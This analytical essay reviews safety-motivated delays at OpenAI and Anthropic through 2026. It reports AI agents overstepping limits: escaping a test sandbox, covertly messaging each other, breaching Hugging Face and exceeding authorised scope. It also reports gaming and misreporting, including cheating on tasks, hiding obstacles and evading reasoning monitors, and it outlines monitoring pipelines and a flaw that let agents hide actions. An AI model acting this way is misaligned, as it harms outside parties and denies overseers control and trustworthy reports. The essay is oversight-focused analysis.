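OpenAI knew about serious safety problems well before it gave them as a reason for delay. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that the company's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan in January. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that minors would gain access. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that the age-detection software had at one point mistaken 12% of minors for adults. With around 100 million teenagers using ChatGPT every week, that error rate could have let in millions of them. OpenAI replied that its software met industry standards and that no such system would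 ever be foolproof. The Next Web reports that when engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out.

Critics had accused OpenAI of exaggerating the dangers of GPT-2 for publicity. When the company delayed adult mode, it had good safety reasons but at first gave a commercial one, which may also have been true. Some investors thought the feature would bring in too little revenue to justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation, and the company closed its video generator, Sora, the same week it shelved adult mode.

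In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Whether it would have caused the feared harm therefore could not be observed directly, but there is some related evidence. By March 2026, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that the ordinary ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Grok, a rival chatbot with looser rules on sexual content, caused an international scandal in January 2026 when people used it to undress real women and children in photographs. Grok is an imperfect comparison because OpenAI's mode would have been limited to text.

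#### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. She had told colleagues that she opposed ChatGPT's adult mode. She also thought that OpenAI's protections against child exploitation material were too weak and that the company could not adequately keep adult content away from teenagers, according to Landymore, in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. OpenAI told her it was firing her for discriminating against a male colleague on the basis of sex, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The company denied any link between her departure and the concerns she had raised, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

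Both headlines call Beiermeister a safety executive. Her team wrote the rules for how people may use OpenAI's products and developed safeguards. That work is related to safety but different from testing models for catastrophic risks. Both articles rely on a single Wall Street Journal report, which drew partly on anonymous sources, so they do not confirm each other.

The timing suggests that her objections may have played a part in her dismissal, but no public evidence establishes whether they did. The advisers raised similar concerns that same month, and OpenAI shelved the feature about eleven weeks after dismissing her. Both events support her judgement of the product, but they are not evidence about why she lost her job. Because she was dismissed, her departure also doesn't count as a public resignation.

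### The cases compared

Most of these delays lasted weeks or months, and only GPT-2 and the open-weight model came with much evidence that outsiders could check.

| Case | Reason given | Length | What outsiders could check | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Fake news, impersonation, spam | Nine months | Smaller versions, partners' research and finally the full model | No strong evidence of misuse by the full release; similar misuse with later models |
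| Claude, 2022–23 | Not speeding up a race | About a year | Almost nothing | The race began without it |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | Safety research and testing | Seven months, only partly a delay | A system card, but not the model's weights | Threats and other misbehaviour in Bing; worst fears not known to have come true |
| Open-weight model, 2025 | More tests before an irreversible release | About three weeks | Published tests and the weights themselves | A research prototype of ransomware; real misuse hard to count |
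| Adult mode, 2025–26 | First other priorities, then research on users' wellbeing | No launch date nine months after the original target | Mostly press reports from unnamed sources | Never launched; related harms alleged or seen in other products |

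## OpenAI in 2026: two training pauses and a cancelled model

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training twice, delayed a model that was dangerously good at hacking, and cancelled that model's successor. It did so mainly because of what its own models had done, or had become able to do, inside the company, whereas in 2019 it held GPT-2 back because of what other people might do with it. The public learned of some of the 2026 events the same day and of others only weeks later.

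| Date in 2026 | Event | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees AI agents exchanging messages and going online without permission | 26 August |
| Mid-July | OpenAI's models break into parts of Hugging Face | 16 July from Hugging Face; OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July |
| July to August | OpenAI pauses RL on its latest models for two weeks | 18 August |
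| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra | Same day |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | Same day |
| 25 September | OpenAI announces a second training pause | Same day |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it has cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | Same day, first from The Wall Street Journal |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training | 23 October |
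| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | Same day |

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models got out, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and then broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model that the company never intended to release and that was about the size of its GPT-5.6 Sol. The models obtained some private data from Hugging Face, but the incident did not affect OpenAI's products or customer data.

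Nobody had told the models to attack another company. They were working as agents, with each copy pursuing its own task over many steps, and they were trying to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it appeared impossible, and some took bigger and bigger risks to find an answer.

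The agents were also supposed to work separately, but they had found a way to leave each other messages, so they could share discoveries and divide up the work. Some agents described the activity as unethical and stopped taking part. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but did so after another agent gave it permission, which that agent had no authority to give.

OpenAI had missed several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and going online. At the start of July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team opened an incident on 5 July, repaired the affected system and let the tests resume. The people leading that response did not know about the agents' message board or how much the agents were communicating. By 8 July the agents had found a new way to exchange messages, and within days they were inside Hugging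 Face's systems. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion.

So OpenAI had already interrupted some of its tests before the attack, fixed the faults it could see and restarted too soon. An interruption gives staff time to investigate, but it doesn't help much if the people who decide when to restart haven't heard what their colleagues know.

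OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but they were not running on these tests. OpenAI later concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be somewhat generous, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

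The models had also been running without many of the protections that customers' versions have. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise the systems around it. That is reassuring about ChatGPT, but the usual checks before a launch would not have prevented the incident, because the danger arose while OpenAI was testing the main model, which it was never going to launch.

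### The first pause

According to OpenAI, it first stopped running its most capable models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It did this immediately, but did not pause training at that point. It allowed code execution again fairly quickly, with more restrictions, then decided case by case what other work could resume. It also isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible and moved staff to security and alignment.

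The two-week pause in RL was in addition to this and covered only the latest models OpenAI intended to release. The pause alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which involved a model OpenAI was testing and did not plan to sell. But training had probably contributed to the problem. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had helped produce the model and found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during the run, and that the training had reinforced them. Pausing RL gave the company a chance to change what it rewarded before its next models learned the same behavior.

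It's hard to date this pause exactly, because OpenAI gave no start or end date and described it on 18 August, after the two weeks were over. There was a hint earlier that month at Black Hat, a security conference, where Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff said that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported the remark, but the audience could not have known from it that OpenAI was pausing any RL.

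The delay also extended beyond the two-week pause. On 18 August and again on 26 August, OpenAI said that its largest planned RL run was still on hold while it studied smaller ones. It wanted to see how the models behaved, check its new safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead. This hold may have set OpenAI back much more than the two-week pause did, or very little if the run would not have been ready anyway. OpenAI did not give a planned start date in either post or say what result would be good enough to begin.

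OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in late September, so it must have resumed that training by then. The pause doesn't show whether the largest run had begun. OpenAI wrote that its security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no figure for the cost.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

While still dealing with the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, the next model it planned to release. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. OpenAI also said that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack.

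The Hugging Face incident involved a model acting against its instructions, while the Astra finding concerned what a model would be able to do. Axios took a post by Sam Altman as a sign that Astra was misaligned, but the quoted passage could equally describe a well-behaved model that had become very good at hacking before the safeguards were ready. Altman wrote only that OpenAI had always promised to act if abilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

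OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements, strengthened the protection of the model's weights, and began monitoring Astra whenever it worked as an agent, including in training. On 18 August, "a significant number" of Astra's workloads were still paused. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first. It could have started with the work most likely to speed up the launch, so this choice is some evidence of its priorities.

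A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay Astra. The length of the delay is uncertain because OpenAI had not announced a release date. It launched the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. By then, further testing had led OpenAI to conclude that Astra did reach the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI released it because it judged the safeguards to be good enough.

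### What OpenAI changed, and what it cost

The first change was stricter isolation. OpenAI now requires stronger barriers around any work that runs model-written code, and around other software that a model's output might compromise. It designed its network controls so that a single failure should not let a model reach the internet or another internal network. It also began investing in automated attacks that use its own models to look for weaknesses in these barriers.

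The new monitoring works in stages:

1. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) that it produces.
2. If the detectors find something suspicious, they pass it to more powerful automated investigators. These look at the model's use of tools, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of its actions. They check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
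3. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system bringing up something concerning.
4. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a real problem or pause the activity.

The last step is a new rule that staff need a good reason to let suspicious activity continue. In early July, by contrast, OpenAI restarted its tests because the people in charge saw no sufficient reason not to. The company also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Those rules might have helped in July even without better detectors.

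The two half-hour periods add up to an hour, in which an agent can do a lot of damage. Responding within an hour would probably have been fast enough in July, when the intrusion developed over several days, but a faster attack might be over before anyone intervened. OpenAI indirectly acknowledges this problem by making fully automatic shutdowns its eventual goal for severe cases.

The monitoring is mandatory for RL and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, OpenAI extended it to all tool use. The overhead is roughly 20%, but it varies considerably by type of work.

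Because monitoring adds 20 units of computing power to every 100 units of monitored work, OpenAI could do only about 83% as much of that work with a fixed amount of computing power. Over a year, this would be like losing about two months of the monitored work, compared with two weeks for the RL pause. The comparison is rough, because the overhead does not apply to everything OpenAI does and the company can buy more computing power. Still, a permanent overhead is probably better evidence of commitment than a short pause, provided that OpenAI keeps the monitoring in place.

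OpenAI also changed how it trains its models. It made more use of graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did, and that reward the model for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It also trains models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them, and to stay within their permissions on long tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra later did worse than its predecessor at staying within its permissions.

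### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra behaved more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol in many of its tests. For example, when working as an agent, it responded more safely to requests to help plan violent attacks or commit fraud. OpenAI also said it was less likely to refuse harmless requests, so the improvement did not come simply from refusing more often.

Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). According to the change log, the company clarified which tests it had built after training the model, and how one test, a honeypot that gives the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave, was related to the training and to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

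These clarifications were important because a good result on a test that closely resembles a model's training shows mostly that the training worked in those situations. It is much weaker evidence of how the model will handle a problem it wasn't prepared for, such as the impossible tasks in July. OpenAI deserves credit for recording the changes openly, but anyone who relied on the card in the first six days had a less complete account of the tests. OpenAI also used GPT-6 Astra's results as the baseline for its next two Astra models.

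### The second pause

On Friday 25 September, less than six weeks after OpenAI described its new safeguards, it announced another training pause. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the decision came hours after a separate disclosure that OpenAI was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites.

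In one case, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, but gathered only public information. In another, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Neither agency reported any harm. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI models, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

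Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) later attributed the pause to a different incident. That September, one of OpenAI's research models had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Bloomberg, adds that the model was supposed to be training in isolation and had connected to an outside chatbot.

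This second explanation fits much better with how OpenAI spent the pause, which was strengthening the barriers around its training environments. Those barriers would do little to stop agents that already had permission to browse government websites from doing too much there. The government incidents may have added to the pressure on OpenAI, but they probably weren't the main reason for the pause.

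#### What the second pause revealed about the first

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had closed some of the connections through which a model might reach the internet, but kept others for purposes such as logging and checking identities. During the second pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out, and they found weaknesses in almost all of these remaining services, as 凤凰网 reports. Each weakness gave them limited access.

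After the first pause, OpenAI's training environments were therefore still considerably less secure than they needed to be. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise in August, when it wrote only that it had "started implementing" stronger requirements. But it had resumed RL on its latest models before testing the remaining connections this thoroughly. Either the first pause was too short or OpenAI did not check thoroughly enough during it.

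The second incident was much less serious than the first, though. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, and Altman wrote on the day the pause was announced that Hugging Face was "still the most severe event we've seen". The new safeguards may have limited the damage, or OpenAI may have been lucky. One incident isn't enough to tell which.

Outside reviewers also found weaknesses in the monitoring. In a pilot earlier in the year, the testing group METR and Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI models, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems. According to Reuters, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it actually used, but the two organisations had not verified this.

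#### Starting again

When OpenAI announced the second pause, it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It resumed six days later, on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October. For about three weeks, outsiders could reasonably have believed that the pause was still going on. They could not compare its length with the seriousness of the problem until OpenAI disclosed the end date.

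After the pause, OpenAI began training its most advanced models without internet access. This restriction has lasted longer than the pause, and OpenAI plans to keep it until it is satisfied with its protections against unauthorised actions online. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training, and so need different protections from the models customers use. Training offline presumably makes it harder to teach models to carry out tasks on the real internet, which customers want them to do.

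The testing also had some benefits outside OpenAI. OpenAI's agents found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and Brotli's developers published corrected versions. But OpenAI was still discovering the extent of its earlier problems, and by late October its review had led it to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. The Hugging Face incident was therefore the worst known case of a fairly common problem.

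As far as is known, the US government did not require either pause. Around the time of the second, President Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Three days after announcing the second pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) says The Wall Street Journal had reported the cancellation earlier that day. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Gangwar writes that people expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help.

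Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had done worse than its predecessor in two areas, reporting its actions and staying within the scope the user had authorised.

Misreporting is a problem because people give work to an agent so that they don't have to watch every step. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program and run all the tests, and the agent skips the tests that keep failing but reports that everything passed. The user may not find out until the program breaks. Even a fairly low rate of false reports can make an agent much less useful, because the user has to check all of its work to find the few reports that are wrong.

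Exceeding its authority is a different failure. The same agent might repair the program correctly but also change a second program that nobody had asked it to touch. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra was willing to go beyond its original task without checking back for directions. An agent that never checks back can seem more capable because it finishes more work without interrupting anyone. Quite possibly, the improvement customers were waiting for and the fault OpenAI found came partly from the same tendency.

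The two failures are considerably worse together. A user can often undo the damage from an unauthorised action if the agent reports it, but may not know there is anything to undo if the agent hides or misdescribes what it did.

#### What outsiders could learn about the decision

OpenAI disclosed which kinds of behaviour had got worse, but how much worse is unclear from the published accounts. Jain called the level of deception high, but OpenAI also said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which sounds like a narrow miss. Both descriptions could be accurate if the bar was very strict or if even the previous model deceived people fairly often. To tell which, an outsider would need both models' scores, the number of tests, examples of the failures and the result OpenAI would have accepted. If the model had launched, its system card would probably have included some of this.

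The Wall Street Journal wrote that OpenAI was scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas the Associated Press wrote that OpenAI was delaying it. OpenAI's confirmation that it would not release the model supports the Journal's account. But the Associated Press's description may be closer to what customers experienced, since they got another Astra model seven weeks later.

Fazl Barez and Andrea Baronchelli, two academics whose reactions the Science Media Centre collected, approved of the decision but found it hard to assess. Their approval was reasonable given what OpenAI had disclosed. Customers lose relatively little by staying with an older model if its successor is worse at telling them what it has done. But the decision was also easier for OpenAI because it had released GPT-6 Astra only 25 days earlier and so still had a new and very capable model to sell.

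The cancellation is evidence that alignment tests could affect a launch. OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of how GPT-6.1 behaved. As far as OpenAI said, the model had not crossed a new threshold for hacking or biological weapons. It is less certain that OpenAI would have made the same decision if GPT-6.1 had been its only competitive model.

### Did GPT-6.2 meet the bar?

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after cancelling GPT-6.1. If Astra replaced GPT-6.1, customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have come out.

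In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Staying within authorised scope was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had got worse, and OpenAI seems to have corrected that problem, or at least avoided repeating it. However, simulated workplaces may not include all the situations that lead models to act improperly in real ones.

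The new models did worse in two tests of honest reporting, more often failing to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. This resembles GPT-6.1's other fault. A user who asks for a summary of ten files and receives one based on nine can easily be misled, even if every sentence in the summary is true.

Leaving out an obstacle may still be less serious than what GPT-6.1 did. A model can fail to mention a missing file because it treated the file as unimportant, without inventing anything or trying to deceive the user. OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions, but that change applies only to Codex. Businesses that build their own software on the model would presumably have to learn of the problem and add similar instructions themselves.

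OpenAI cannot have required a new model to do at least as well as the last one on every honesty test, because GPT-6.2 would have failed. The company must have considered how serious the failures were, how far it could reduce them and how well the model did elsewhere. That is a sensible way to decide, but it gives OpenAI a lot of freedom, and outsiders can't check whether it treated the two models alike without GPT-6.1's scores.

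Two findings also give some reason to trust GPT-6.2's good results less. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of system cards, quotes them in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when OpenAI was evaluating it, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that can recognise a test might behave better during it than at work. The findings don't prove that GPT-6.2 does this, but they make a reduction in improper actions harder to interpret.

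The evasion result also matters for the rest of OpenAI's safety work. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published the day after the launch, describes close monitoring as one of the main protections when the company uses a model internally. The monitoring system OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident examines a model's internal activity and actions as well as its written reasoning. But the reasoning is an important part of what the system reads, and if a model reveals less there, the system has to catch more through the other two.

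On the public evidence, GPT-6.2 probably met the standard for staying within its authority that GPT-6.1 had missed. It is unclear whether it met the same standard for honest reporting, because it also did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two tests of honest reporting and OpenAI released it anyway. The most useful addition would be GPT-6.1's results on the tests that GPT-6.2 took, which OpenAI could publish without releasing the cancelled model.

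## Anthropic in 2026: a restricted release and a delayed training run

Anthropic had two main delays in 2026. In April it kept a finished model from the public because of what people might do with it, and in November it delayed training its next model. Between the two, its models misbehaved during tests, as OpenAI's had, and it restricted some of its own work.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but said it would not make the model generally available because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. According to the announcement, Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A criminal with access to the model could have looked for such flaws and exploited them.

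Anthropic instead gave Mythos to organisations that could repair software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model.

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising it, as OpenAI's critics complained about GPT-2. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to turn flaws into working attacks, and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear whether Mythos was much better in practice at finding flaws.

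This supports the decision to restrict the model, since attackers need working exploits. It is less encouraging for Project Glasswing, because defenders mainly need to find flaws before anyone else does. Working exploits still help defenders somewhat by showing which flaws are urgent.

#### What the restriction bought

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The public therefore waited nine weeks for a model of this class, not counting the period from 12 June to 1 July, when a government order took Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market.

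Nine weeks is a little under a third of the seven-month lead that Epoch AI estimated, and less than the 90 days that security researchers commonly give a software maker to fix a flaw before disclosing it. When Anthropic announced Mythos, developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found.

Some developers fixed their software quickly. In April, Mozilla reported that version 150 of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. But Mozilla has a professional security team and can update most of its users' browsers automatically. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may take much longer, and hospitals and factories often run old software that they rarely update. The restriction probably gave the most help to the organisations that were already best at defending themselves.

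The safeguards on Fable 5 partly make up for the short wait. If they work, the public got the model in June without its full hacking ability, and developers could keep making repairs.

Anthropic may also have broken its own rules, which require it to publish a separate risk analysis once it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argues that the company failed to do this. The restricted release makes it harder to tell whether Mythos has been publicly deployed, although thousands of people may be able to use it.

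### Limits after the summer's incidents

That summer, Claude models acted on real systems during tests. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which Python programmers download code. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, the same model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute ran the test with internet access on and the model's hacking safeguards off, and said no harm resulted.

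In July, a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The website marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two months it took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable", Fortune reported.

On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. In most of the cases it reviewed, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

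Unlike OpenAI's pauses, this measure applied to tests, not training. It protects outsiders from a model that misbehaves during a test, but makes the tests less realistic and perhaps easier for the model to recognise.

Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Amodei disclosed this only in his November essay, in a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). He does not name the model there or say how long the limit lasted, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was a serious sacrifice.

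*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in the months before the essay. Most of them came from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), and they moved indefinitely. In November, Anthropic was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. If 100 people spend six weeks on safety work, that is about 11 years of one person's time.

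### Three measures in one essay

On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes legislation and describes the voluntary measures Anthropic was already taking. Three of those measures slow the company down, each at a different stage.

| Measure | What stops | What continues | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | Pretraining of the next frontier model | Smaller-scale research and development | In January, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
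| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Sales of existing models | When Anthropic has improved its misuse classifiers enough |
| Waiting period | Use of a new frontier model for capabilities research | Other uses, including safety research | 14 days after Anthropic finishes training the model |

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Rumours had spread that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them, and Nolan reports that some experts thought some of the claims were probably exaggerated.

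The release pause concerns misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic had found that they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause delayed some launches, but customers still had fairly new models, since Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

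Anthropic decides when each of these conditions is met, and neither includes a test score that outsiders could check. The company could start pretraining in January and truthfully say it was satisfied whether its security had improved a lot or only slightly.

The waiting period has a clear length, but it is only "an experiment". It applies to each new model that advances the frontier and is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes starting at only 10 days but forbidding all internal use except safety testing. Anthropic's version forbids only one kind of use, though probably the one that most affects the speed of AI progress.

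The outside evaluators working inside Anthropic may be able to check some of this, such as whether researchers were using a new model too early, which nobody could tell from a press release. Johnson reports that the evaluators include people from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

#### Not a six-week delay of a release

Some headlines did not distinguish the training delay from the pause in releases. Gangwar's headline reported that Anthropic had delayed "its next Claude model by at least six weeks", and Nolan's described a pause on the model's release, although both articles explain that the delay was to training. Johnson treats the pause in releases as the six-week delay in the article itself. Ortutay (2026) correctly reported a delay to training in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, for the Associated Press.

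The difference matters because a company that delays a release already has the model. When a company delays pretraining, the model does not exist yet, and customers would not have received it for months anyway. Anthropic had given no launch date for its next model, so nobody outside the company can say how late the launch will be. It could be more than six weeks late if the filters are not ready, or less if the company saves time elsewhere.

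### Why 42 days of delay may postpone danger by only two or three

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

A delay's effect is its length minus the progress, measured in days, that the company makes anyway. If a six-week (42-day) delay makes dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later, Anthropic still makes about 39 to 40 days' worth of progress towards them in that time. The effect is therefore about 5% to 7% of the delay.

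The estimate comes from a model of a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. Lifland stresses that research and development continue during the pretraining delay. Researchers can still test new methods on smaller models, and they can still use the best existing Claude.

A simplified calculation shows why the number is so small. Because of the delay, Anthropic's researchers will spend 42 days, some months from now, working with the old model when they would otherwise have had the new one. If the new model would make their research 5% faster, they could do those 42 days of work in 40 days with it, so the delay sets their research back 2 days. If the new model would make research about 8% faster, the delay sets it back 3 days.

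The result depends heavily on how much better the new model is. If it made research 50% faster, the work done during the 42-day delay would have taken 28 days, so the delay would set research back by 14 days. If the new model were the first with some dangerous ability, the delay could postpone that ability by up to 42 days. The AI Futures Project's figure is a median, so it does not rule out these larger effects.

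The company also makes up some of the lost time later. annawang warns that delaying training creates an "algorithmic overhang", meaning that methods keep improving while the company waits. If better methods double what a given amount of computing power can achieve every six months, a run that starts six weeks late gets about 17% more out of the same chips and produces a better model than it would have without the delay.

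Pretraining is also only one source of progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on how well their models predict text, which is what pretraining improves. He acknowledged that such limits would miss advances made outside pretraining (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic might use the time and computing power freed by the delay to further train models it had already pretrained. If so, the delay would make those models improve faster.

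Amodei writes that smaller-scale research will let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". This seems to contradict the AI Futures Project, but the two may be measuring different delays. The next model could be a month late even if the dangerous capabilities that follow it are only three days late.

#### Comparison with other ways of slowing down

The 14-day wait is a third as long as the pretraining delay, but forecasters expect it to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, considerably more if Anthropic continues the practice. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the effect using the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

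| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

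The wait has a larger effect than the one-time pretraining delay because it happens again with each new model, and each slowdown makes the next model arrive later. However, the estimates for the wait assume that the company applies it throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, which Anthropic has not promised to do. Gould and Bostock also don't independently confirm Lifland's figures, because they used the same model that produced them.

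Even the longer wait would be much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. The AI Futures Project prefers to limit the share of computing power that companies spend on making their models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the period of runaway progress, by about a year. The company in their example spends 64% of its computing power on this research, so the cap would cut that share by more than three quarters. The cap would slow research every day, whereas a late pretraining run mostly doesn't affect it.

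### The case for the delay

Defenders of the delay can accept the estimate, because the delay has other purposes. It gives Anthropic's security staff six more weeks to prepare against theft before there are new weights to protect, even if dangerous capabilities come only slightly later. If they use the time well, the delay could be worthwhile.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, argues that Anthropic announced more than a delay, since it is also moving researchers to safety work and improving its security. These changes could last much longer than six weeks. Anthropic might also have made them without any delay, in which case the delay deserves less of the credit.

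Amodei hopes above all to influence other companies. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a leading company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and rivals copy it because job candidates and customers favour it. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind also delayed their next training runs, the three delays together could have a larger effect than Anthropic's alone. By early December it was too soon to tell whether they would. Lifland also sees some value in the delay as practice, since a company that has tried a 14-day wait may find a longer one easier.

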